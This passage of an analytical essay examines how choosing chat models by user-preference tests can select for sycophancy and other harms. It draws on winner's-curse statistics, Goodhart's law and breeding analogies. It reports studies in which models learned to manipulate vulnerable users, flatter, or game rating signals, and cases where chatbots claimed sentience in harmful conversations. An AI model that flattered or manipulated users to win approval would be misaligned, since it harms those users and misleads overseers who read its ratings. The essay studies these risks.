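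The best of 20 variants can gain 50 points only if the variants' true scores differ, with a spread of about 26 points. Under the shrinkage formula, only about 3 of those 50 points then come from luck, and the other 47 are a real advantage with Arena voters. Singh and colleagues count all 50 as bias because they compare the winner with a typical variant, which is reasonable if the concern is that a rival with one entry competes against the best of 20. LMArena counts only the excess over the winner's own true score, which is what matters for predicting how the published model will do. The 26-point spread is inferred from a simulation, and nobody has published the real spread of Meta's 27 scores.

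If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. If the score already rested on 3,000 votes, 2,000 more would cut the 3 points of luck to a little under 2. Later votes would shrink the luck towards zero, but no number of them would remove the 47 points. The operators don't see that as a problem. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", but whether it is depends on why people prefer the winner.

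### Luck in benchmarks and in updates

The winner's curse inflates the top score on a benchmark even when nobody hides any results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each subset, and measured how far the top model's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

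Xu and colleagues estimate the exaggeration at 0.9 points for two models tied at 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Their correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

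An exaggeration of 0.9 points is smaller than the simple formula would suggest. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and Xu and colleagues placed 13 models in the leading group. Thirteen equally good models with independent errors would give an exaggeration of 3 points. One reason for the difference is that all the models attempt the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises every score together and does not help one model overtake another. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the exaggeration falls to

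$$s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m(N).$$

A correlation of 0.75 between the candidates' errors halves the overestimate of the winner's score. A similar reduction applies when a company compares checkpoints on one fixed set of prompts, but it is small in an A/B test because each arm contains different people.

Correlation between variants also matters when judging claims from companies that may have tested many variants in secret. Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a company could have tested with its published lead still being statistically significant, given how similar the variants were. In their examples, 27 related variants required the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. Of the 394 gaps they examined between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were too small to be significant even if each company had tested only one model, so hidden selection could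 matter for only the other three.

After a release, the same luck can distort the comparison with the next update. Suppose a company picks a model because it did best on a set of test questions, then trains an improved version and compares the two on the same questions. The old model's score includes the luck that helped it win, and the new model's score probably includes less, so the improvement looks smaller than it is. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) use this as a safeguard, because it makes a company less likely to approve an update that is no better. They also prove that an exact test can keep the chance of a false upgrade below 5% when the company reuses the old results, provided it fixed the plan for the update before seeing those results.

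Reusing results also saves money. With 256 new evaluations, a company can compare the models on 256 questions if it already has the old model's answers, but on only 128 if it must run both. However, some good updates will fail the comparison. The safeguard can also stop working, for example if the company makes many updates and uses the old questions to choose the best, because luck then inflates the new model's score too.

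### Metrics that played no part in the choice

A company that chooses by return rate will usually look at other measures too, such as complaints or a sycophancy score. The winner's results on those are biased only if their errors are correlated with the errors in the return rate. Suppose the correlation is $r$ and the second measure has standard error $s_H$. Among equally good candidates, the winner's error on the second measure averages

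$$r \times s_H \times m(N).$$

If $r$ is zero, so is the bias. This fits an experiment by Chen and Li, in which reusing the selection questions made updates look worse, as expected. When they set the covariance between the selection score and the measured gain to zero in their statistical model of the experiment, the effect disappeared.

Measures taken on the same users are often correlated. A test arm that happens to get contented users will probably have more return visits and fewer complaints. Suppose the complaint rate has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and its error has a correlation of −0.5 with the error in the return rate. If the company picks the candidate with the highest return rate out of 20, that candidate's measured complaint rate will be about 0.19 points too low on average. If 3% of users would really complain, the test will show about 2.8%, so the model will look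 safer than it is.

A sycophancy test on a fixed set of prompts avoids this, because its errors don't depend on which users were assigned to which arm. But the test must play no part in choosing the candidate. If the company uses it as a pass mark, some candidates will pass by luck, and those that pass will look less sycophantic than they are. Ash's offline safety and sycophancy tests are used this way, so the scores of a prompt that passes them are probably slightly too good.

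### Exaggerated benefit is not harm

The winner's curse is worst when all the candidates are identical, and in that case users get the same model whichever candidate wins. The company believes in a benefit that does not exist, but this belief does not make the model more sycophantic or dangerous.

The overestimate can still lead to a bad decision. A company that has found a flaw in the winner has to weigh it against the winner's apparent advantage, and an extra 0.93 points of return visits might persuade the company to accept the flaw. OpenAI faced a choice of this kind when its testers disliked HH and its users seemed to like it. The errors also add up over time. If a company sums the measured gains from a year of launches, the errors do not cancel out, because the company was more likely to launch changes with errors in their favor.

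More data would shrink this exaggeration. With a hundred times as many users, it would fall from 0.93 points to 0.09 in the 20-candidate example. But the company would also become much better at finding the candidate that users actually like most, and so at selecting for whatever other traits come with being liked.

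## How choosing for preference can also choose for harm

Retesting the winning model on new users corrects its score but doesn't remove its faults. If the candidates that people like most also tend to be more harmful, a company that picks the best-liked one will tend to pick a more harmful one, however accurately it measures preference. This is called correlated selection, and animal breeders have long dealt with it. *Combining multi-OMICs information to identify key-regulator genes* notes that in cattle, gene variants associated with high production can also reduce fertility or affect death rates.

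### Four premises

The argument that a preference test selects for harm needs four things to be true:

1. The candidates differ in how harmful they are.
2. Among these candidates, the more harmful ones tend to be liked more.
3. Nothing else in the selection process removes the harmful ones.
4. The company compares enough candidates, or repeats the process often enough, for the effect to matter.

If all the candidates are equally harmful, the choice makes no difference to the harm, which comes from something they share, such as their training data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints from every major stage of training of three open models. On a benchmark that counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, OLMo 3 scored 60.5% after fine-tuning on example answers, 63.8% after training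 on preferences, and 67.9% when finished. But averaged over all three models and all three benchmarks, the fine-tuned checkpoints were already about as sycophantic as the finished models. If a company chose among late checkpoints of such a model, the candidates would share most of their sycophancy.

If users are indifferent to a harm, the model that wins a preference test is on average no more harmful than one picked at random. If they dislike the harm, the test helps to remove it. This may sometimes happen with sycophancy, since participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) disliked a model that was more sycophantic than the baseline.

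Earlier screening can strengthen the correlation between a harmful trait and user preference among the finalists, which is the correlation that matters. Suppose users value a model's ability and its flattery equally, the two are unrelated, and ability has twice the standard deviation of flattery. Flattery then has a correlation of 0.45 with being liked. If the company drops the weaker models, so that ability varies only half as much as flattery among those left, the correlation rises to 0.89, because the remaining models differ mainly in flattery. This could have happened in OpenAI's April 2025 test, where the finalists were the versions with the highest scores for intelligence and safety.

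A company can also measure the harm and count it when choosing a model. Dairy breeders eventually added fertility to the scores they select on. Norway has done so since 1972, using the share of heifers that did not need a second insemination within 56 days, according to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*. A chatbot company could likewise add sycophancy to its scores, or refuse to release any model whose sycophancy is above a limit. But this works only for harms that the company measures. A model that passes a sycophancy test could still be chosen because it makes users dependent on it.

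The number of candidates matters less than one might expect. Choosing between two is enough for a small effect, and the effect grows slowly as more are added.

### The size of the effect

The calculation is simplest if preference and harm are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and average harm changes linearly with preference. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true preference values, $\sigma_H$ the standard deviation of their harm, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The user test has standard error $s$, and its errors are independent of harm.

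The winner's score is on average $\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}\,m(N)$ above the candidates' average, where $m(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Part of that lead is luck. Shrinkage keeps the fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of it, so the winner's true preference value is $\tau^2 m(N)/\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$ above average. Each unit of true preference comes with $\rho\sigma_H/\tau$ units of harm. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected harm above the candidate average:

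$$\rho\,\sigma_H\,\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\,m(N).$$

The middle fraction is a noise factor. It equals the correlation between measured and true preference, which is 1 when the test has no error.

With 20 candidates, a correlation of 0.3 and a noise factor of 0.8, the result is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times 1.87 \times \sigma_H \approx 0.45\,\sigma_H.$$

If the candidates' scores on a sycophancy test have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will be about 2.2 points more sycophantic than a random pick, on average. It will be worse than the average candidate about 68% of the time. The risk of a very harmful model rises more steeply. About 2.3% of candidates are at least two standard deviations more harmful than average, but the winner is that harmful nearly 6% of the time. With five candidates instead of 20, the expected extra harm falls to $0.28\,\sigma_H$, and with two it falls to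 $0.14\,\sigma_H$.

Breeders use the same formula. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* uses it to predict how selecting cattle on their methane emissions would change their feed intake and growth. The calculation multiplies the genetic correlation between the two traits, the accuracy of selection, the selection intensity and the spread of the trait being predicted, then divides by the length of a generation to get a yearly rate. Breeding from 7% of the males gives a selection intensity of 1.92, which is about as strict as picking the best of 20 models.

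### Better tests select harder

A larger test reduces the winner's curse but increases the extra harm. The table uses the earlier example of 20 candidates, whose true return rates vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the same assumed correlation of 0.3 between harm and preference.

| Users per candidate | Exaggeration of winner's return rate (points) | Real gain in return rate (points) | Extra harm |
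|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1.67 | 0.42 | $0.25\,\sigma_H$ |
| 9,600 | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.40\,\sigma_H$ |
| 38,400 | 0.21 | 0.84 | $0.50\,\sigma_H$ |
| 960,000 | 0.01 | 0.93 | $0.56\,\sigma_H$ |

The extra harm grows as the test becomes more precise, because a more precise test is better at finding the candidate that users like most. Statistical corrections for the winner's curse don't reduce this harm, since they adjust the estimate of how much users like the chosen model without changing the model itself.

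In every row, each point of real gain comes with $0.6\,\sigma_H$ of extra harm. A noisy test leads to less harm only because it also picks out less of what users like. A company could get the same result by picking at random more often, so the lower harm is not a reason to run sloppy tests.

### Harm can build up over rounds

Companies repeat this process. Meta, for example, deployed eight new versions of its social chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025. Suppose that after each release a company builds 20 new candidates whose average preference and harm equal the last winner's. Suppose also that the spread, the correlation and the test noise stay the same, and that nobody corrects the harm between rounds. The increases add up, so after five rounds the product is expected to be $5 \times 0.45 \approx 2.2\,\sigma_H$ more harmful than the average candidate in the first set. Testing all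 100 candidates in a single round would have added only $0.6\,\sigma_H$.

Chance also matters less as the rounds go on, because the expected increase in harm grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The chance that the released model is less harmful than the starting average is about 32% after one round, 15% after five and 2% after 20.

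It is a strong assumption that nothing changes between rounds. In breeding, selection tends to use up genetic variation, which slows further change. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* describes a finding in pigs that heritability had halved for some traits, while the genetic correlations between production and fertility had become more extreme. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* reports that in plant breeding, selecting on a weighted total of several traits made the correlation between those traits more unfavourable within a few cycles than setting a separate minimum for each trait did. Model development differs from breeding in that engineers can create new variation in every round by changing the data, the rewards or the prompt, so a company need not run out of it.

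A more important limit is that users may prefer a certain level of a trait. If they like some flattery but find a lot of it annoying, the correlation will shrink as the models approach the level users like best, and then the drift will stop. That would explain why participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did not want more sycophancy than the baseline model gave them. But the level users like best could still be bad for them.

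Companies also fix problems they notice. Nie and colleagues tracked a dozen features of the responses over 15 versions of Meta's chatbot. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it, though it still ended up more than three times as high as in the first version. Neither trait is harmful in itself, and training probably affected them more than selection did. But the team could correct emoji use because it was tracking it. Its list of response metrics does not include sycophancy, so a similar drift there could have gone unnoticed.

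### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the idea that selecting on a measure can spoil it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus something else, so anything with a very high score probably has a lot of that something else. The winner's curse and the harm formula above are both of this kind. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Choosing prompts for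 Ash, the mental-health chatbot, by return visits carries this risk. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with different goals who exploits the measure.

The harm formula assumes a straight line, so extremal Goodhart is a problem for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data that a reward model learned from, it will keep favouring longer answers even when extra length no longer improves them. Warmth could work the same way if a little more helps users but a lot more only pleases them. A single test among similar finalists probably won't push warmth that far, but several rounds might. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, warn that the problem may not be visible while selection is weak.

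A simple model shows when choosing for preference makes users worse off overall. Let $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is how much users like a model, $G$ is how much it really benefits them, and $\xi$ is everything else that makes them like it, such as flattery. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case where $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal and may be correlated. For each extra point of $M$, the average benefit changes by

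$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c},$$

where $a$ is the variance of $G$, $b$ the variance of $\xi$, and $c$ their covariance. They call the result "benign" when $G$ varies more than $\xi$. The fraction is then positive, so better-liked models are also better for users on average, even though preference becomes a poor guide to differences among the very top scorers.

Finalists that have passed the same quality checks might not meet that condition, because they could differ little in real benefit and a lot in flattery. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so better-liked models are on average worse for users. For this to happen, it is enough that flattery varies a lot and tends to come with less benefit.

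### Heavy tails

The bell curve makes very unusual candidates extremely rare. Suppose instead that most candidates' true return rates differ by only about half a point, but one candidate in 50 makes users dependent on it, which raises its return rate by five points. A company that picked a candidate at random would have a 2% chance of releasing such a model. If it tests 20 candidates with 9,600 users each and releases the winner, there is a 33% chance that the test includes at least one such model, and if it does, one will almost certainly win. Over five such rounds, the chance of releasing at least one is 87%. However, about two-thirds of rounds include no such model, and their data would show no link between preference and dependence.

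El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the harm done by strict selection depends on the tail of $\xi$. They first assume that $\xi$ is independent of $G$. If both are normal, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top scorers fades very slowly as selection gets stricter, and selection keeps working. If $G$ is bounded and $\xi$ follows a power law, which is very heavy-tailed (extreme values are much more common than under the bell curve), the correlation among the top scorers turns negative. As selection gets stricter in this case, the average benefit first rises, then falls back to that of a random pick.

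The winner's expected benefit can't fall below the average for all candidates while $\xi$ is independent of $G$. A candidate with more real benefit needs a smaller $\xi$ to reach a given score, so the candidates that reach it are, on average, at least as good as the whole group. Heavy tails alone can therefore waste a company's effort, but they can't make the winner worse on average than a random pick. That can happen only if the things that make people like a model are connected with how much it harms them, as in the second premise.

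With such a connection, the results get much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which $\xi$ is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when $G$ is small. As selection gets stricter, the average benefit goes to zero, the lowest value possible in their example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a case where the average benefit falls without limit, because the tail of $\xi$ is heaviest for the most harmful candidates. An ordinary check would still find that preference and benefit were positively correlated, since $\xi$ averages zero and has the same variance at every level of benefit.

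They also simulate a simple recommendation algorithm whose user gets hooked on what it recommends. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimates how easily the user gets hooked. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the setting that does best on the measure has a true satisfaction score of only 986, compared with about 56,500 for the best setting.

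El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this toy example is not compelling evidence about real systems. No company picks from 100,000 finalists in an A/B test. The theorems describe what happens as selection becomes arbitrarily strict, and choosing the best of 20 is much less strict. It is also unclear whether the differences between chat models are heavy-tailed. A company cannot find out from one test, because 20 candidates are too few to reveal much about the one-in-a-thousand case.

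### Is choosing one of twenty too weak to matter?

One could object that an A/B test does little to shape a model. Choosing one of $N$ candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, or about 4.3 bits for 20 candidates. Training on a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can convey up to a million bits. On this view, training determines how a model behaves, and the final choice adjusts it only slightly.

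The objection is right that selection is limited, because picking the best of $N$ can make any type of model at most $N$ times as likely as it would be in a random pick. If one candidate in a million has an elaborate strategy for manipulating users, the chance that the winner of a 20-candidate test has it is at most 20 in a million. Training can build up such a strategy by rewarding each small step towards it, but selection can only pick a candidate that already has it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, a way of choosing that relies on a similar limit. A company using it might pick at random from the best five of its 20 candidates. This would lower the limit from 20 times to four, but it would also lose some of the benefit of choosing.

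Still, a few bits of selection can have a large effect when the options are very different. Choosing between two medicines takes one bit, whether they are nearly identical or one of them is poisonous. In the example where one candidate in 50 makes users dependent, the 4.3 bits raised the chance of releasing such a model from 2% to 33%.

Gao and colleagues compared selection and training on the same signal. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they pushed up a smaller model's score in two ways, either by generating $n$ answers and keeping the best (best-of-$n$) or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell. To measure how far each method had changed the answers, they used the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-$n$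 it is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is only about 14 bits even for the best of 60,000 answers. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for both the improvement and the later decline. But when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller model, the results were much more alike. They concluded that KL divergence is a bad way to compare how hard two methods optimise, since a model can change a great deal in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. Counting bits has the same weakness, because many of the bits in a million ratings may have little effect on how much users like the model.

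Best-of-$n$ picks a new winner for every prompt, while a company running an A/B test picks one model for all prompts. The company's choice is a much weaker form of selection, so this experiment does not show that an A/B test is as powerful as training. The experiment also leaves out cases where people prefer something bad for them, because it uses the large reward model's scores to define what is good.

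Repeated rounds are a better reply to the objection. Five rounds of choosing among 20 candidates convey about 22 bits, as much as a single choice among 3.2 million. In the normal model, the single choice would add $1.2\,\sigma_H$ of harm, while the five rounds would add $2.2\,\sigma_H$. The single choice adds less because candidates far out in the tail of one group are very rare. In repeated rounds, the company builds each new group around the last winner, so models that would have been rare in the first group become common in later ones.

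New feedback in each round doesn't necessarily help, because if users really do prefer flattery, new users will prefer it too. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh data during reinforcement learning would reduce the later decline in quality, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, but would not reduce regressional Goodhart.

Offline screening also adds to the selection while requiring few extra users. Suppose a company has 200 checkpoints, uses predicted preference to cut them to ten, and then runs an A/B test on those. If the prediction has a correlation of 0.5 with true preference, and its errors are unrelated to harm, the winner's expected extra harm is about $0.62\,\sigma_H$. With an A/B test of the same size on ten checkpoints picked at random, it would be $0.37\,\sigma_H$. A useless prediction would add nothing, and the teams behind GitHub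 Copilot found little sign that their offline benchmarks predicted what users would do. But a reward model that overrates flattering answers would add more harm than the prediction in this example.

Training on a preference signal probably still affects harm more than selecting by it in most cases, but it does not always increase harm. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues, and by 4.2 points on average in those four. In the example where candidates' sycophancy scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the best-liked of 20 added 2.2 points, which is smaller but not negligible. A company that trains on thumbs ratings and then selects by them could get both increases, because training changes the candidates' average harm and the formula gives only how far the winner is above that average.

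## Do users prefer harmful behaviour?

The estimate that the best-liked of 20 candidates would be $0.45\,\sigma_H$ more harmful than average relied on an assumed correlation of 0.3 between how harmful a candidate is and how much users like it. No company has published the real figure. Researchers have studied related questions, such as whether people prefer a flattering chatbot to a candid one, and how they rate conversations that could hurt them. Most of the results suggest that people like some harmful behaviour, but how strongly this would show up when a company compares 20 versions of its own model is much less clear.

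### Flattering and candid versions

The most direct test is to give people versions of a model that differ in sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, using conversations about interpersonal conflicts that were hypothetical in one study and live in the other. In both studies, people who got the sycophantic version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted it 6% to 9% more. They also became less willing to repair the relationship, so the change that raised the model's ratings also did some harm.

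People also choose sycophantic AI when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected if nobody had a preference. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

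A more recent experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, complicates this. Using system prompts, they instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini, the "objective" persona, to put accuracy before agreement, and two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. A fourth version, the baseline, had no persona prompt. Ash's developers also make candidates by rewriting system prompts, so comparing these versions resembles a real choice between candidates. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 398 people to the four versions. About half discussed policy questions with the model, and the rest got feedback on emails they had written.

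When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain would have missed a real difference of half a standard deviation about 30% of the time, so a moderate preference in either direction is still possible.

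These results fit together if users like sycophancy only up to about the level that ordinary models already have. Cheng and colleagues compared their sycophantic model with a deliberately non-sycophantic one, whereas Naveed and Fain's baseline was already sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. If this explanation is right, the correlation between sycophancy and liking would be positive when a company's candidates range from candid to ordinary, and close to zero when they are all at least as sycophantic as the current model. User tests might then do more to keep a model sycophantic than to make it more so, because the more candid candidate would keep losing.

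Averages also hide disagreement between users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, and about 9.5% of them contained serious worries that ChatGPT validates harmful thoughts or encourages bad decisions. One user complained that they could no longer trust its evaluations. But people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, and many other users may not have.

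### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, for what they call disempowerment potential, which has three forms. A conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion. The user might hand over moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Or the user might hand over personal decisions and actions, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

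Claude Opus 4.5 graded each form in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly weak check, since a grader that called everything mild would also be within one level of every human grade except severe.

To find out how common the problem is, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe form was potential for distorting reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of the problem, compared with under 1% in software development.

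They then analysed a separate set of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, in each of its three forms.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had adopted a false belief with the AI's encouragement, and in some cases had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. These conversations still got more positive ratings than the baseline. Ratings were well below the baseline when users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice or moral judgements, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. This doesn't show that users generally rate bad advice poorly, because the researchers identified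 these cases partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and users who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs up. Users who acted just as unwisely but never regretted it would mostly be missing from this group.

None of this proves that disempowering behaviour causes higher ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who come looking for validation may be generous raters. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it isn't only because people rate personal conversations higher than coding sessions.

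Timing could also create a misleading link between disempowerment potential and positive ratings. The share of positive ratings rose from about 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially from June 2025. Flagged conversations are therefore more likely to come from months with high ratings. This effect is probably small. If the flagged share had doubled in June 2025 and users were indifferent to disempowerment, flagged conversations would score only about 0.9 points above the baseline.

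Disempowerment potential may not always be harmful. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1pm asks the AI to "just decide for me". Both answers say to eat first and then go back to work. The grader counted the first as disempowering because it gave direct orders, but not the second, which handed the decision back to the user. Many people would prefer the first answer, perhaps with good reason, so some of the apparent preference for disempowerment may come from wanting a plain answer.

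### A preference model that did not select for harm

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether selection itself would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such answers and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model then picked the best answer from sets of up to 32. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the sets grew.

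This comparison is better controlled than the user ratings, because all the answers respond to the same question from the same person. It suggests that the correlation between this model's preferences and disempowerment was close to zero on these prompts. However, the grader sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, and this noise could have hidden a weak effect.

The preference model had also been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so its scores do not represent ordinary users' thumbs-up ratings. A company may be able to weaken the link between preference and harm by choosing a better measure of preference. But this model did not remove disempowering answers, even though its training was partly meant to discourage harmful ones.

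### Training on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one experiment with therapy-like conversations, 98% of the simulated users rated answers sensibly. The other 2%, whose background information suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, gave high ratings to answers that encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest properly.

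Williams and colleagues examined the checkpoint with the highest reward because a company would probably choose that one. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. But the researchers had decided in advance how the manipulable users would rate answers. The experiment shows how such ratings can affect a model during training, but it doesn't measure how many real people would give them.

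Since then, companies have reported training on real user reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that some Claude users reward answers that confirm false beliefs. None of these findings shows a released model learning to single out vulnerable users. Meta saw milder, more general changes when it trained on real reactions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would add a "Love" reaction, a heart, to a Meta AI response. About one response in 1,000 gets a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight they gave this prediction. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

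| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

In Meta's offline tests, the versions that earned more hearts were less helpful and less safe. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a reward model and has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but shrink the 16% fall to about 2%. Safety was no worse in the aggressive version than in the moderate one, so it did not decline steadily as hearts increased.

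The 9.7% increase is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 19%, because even a million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts in the baseline arm and 1,100 in the moderate arm. The true interval is probably wider, because Han and colleagues assigned users, not prompts, to the versions but treated every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user may give many hearts. If users sent ten prompts each, a correlation of 0.02 between the same user's reactions would make the result non-significant. The 28% increase is much more certain, with an interval from about 19% to 37%, and would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

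The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, but the trained versions also said goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

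Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Sharma and colleagues also found the most disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether users became more dependent or deluded. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can become better liked while doing worse on some tests, but not that the extra hearts came from people it was harming.

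### Romance, sentience and long conversations

A company that chose models by how many messages users sent would probably reject one that said needless goodbyes, because they tend to end conversations. But it might favour models with other problems. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using chatbots. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

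Moore and colleagues had a language model label the messages for 28 features, such as flattery, romantic interest and claims that the chatbot was sentient. The model's labels often differed from human ones, but agreed closely with them on the chatbot's romantic messages and claims of sentience. The researchers then tested which features predicted how much longer a conversation would last. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

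The analysis cannot show that romance keeps people talking, because it adjusts for how far through the conversation each message came. If two messages are both halfway through their conversations, the one with more messages after it must also have more before it. The result may therefore mean only that romantic messages are common in long conversations, not that they make conversations longer. Users who are already attached to the chatbot may both talk longer and bring up romance. The chatbot often followed the user's lead, and was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in its next few messages after the user had done so.

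The sample also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm. Among messages where the model was known, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o, but Moore and colleagues had too little data to say how it differed from GPT-5, which is what a company choosing between models needs to know.

### From conversations to candidates

The selection formula uses the correlation, across candidates, between how much users like each candidate on average and how harmful it is on average. Most of the evidence from real use is about the correlation across individual conversations, which can have the opposite sign.

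Suppose candidate A produces disempowering conversations 1% of the time and candidate B 2% of the time. With either model, users give a thumbs-up to 90% of those conversations. They give a thumbs-up to 80% of A's other conversations and 79% of B's, perhaps because B's tendency to please users makes it worse at ordinary tasks. Users rate disempowering conversations higher with both models, but overall approval is 80.1% for A and 79.2% for B, so a company choosing by thumbs ratings would release A, the less harmful model.

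Something similar may have happened at Meta. Han and colleagues say that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, yet the versions trained to earn more hearts scored lower on helpfulness. They think this happened because more of the training effort went to hearts and less to helpfulness.

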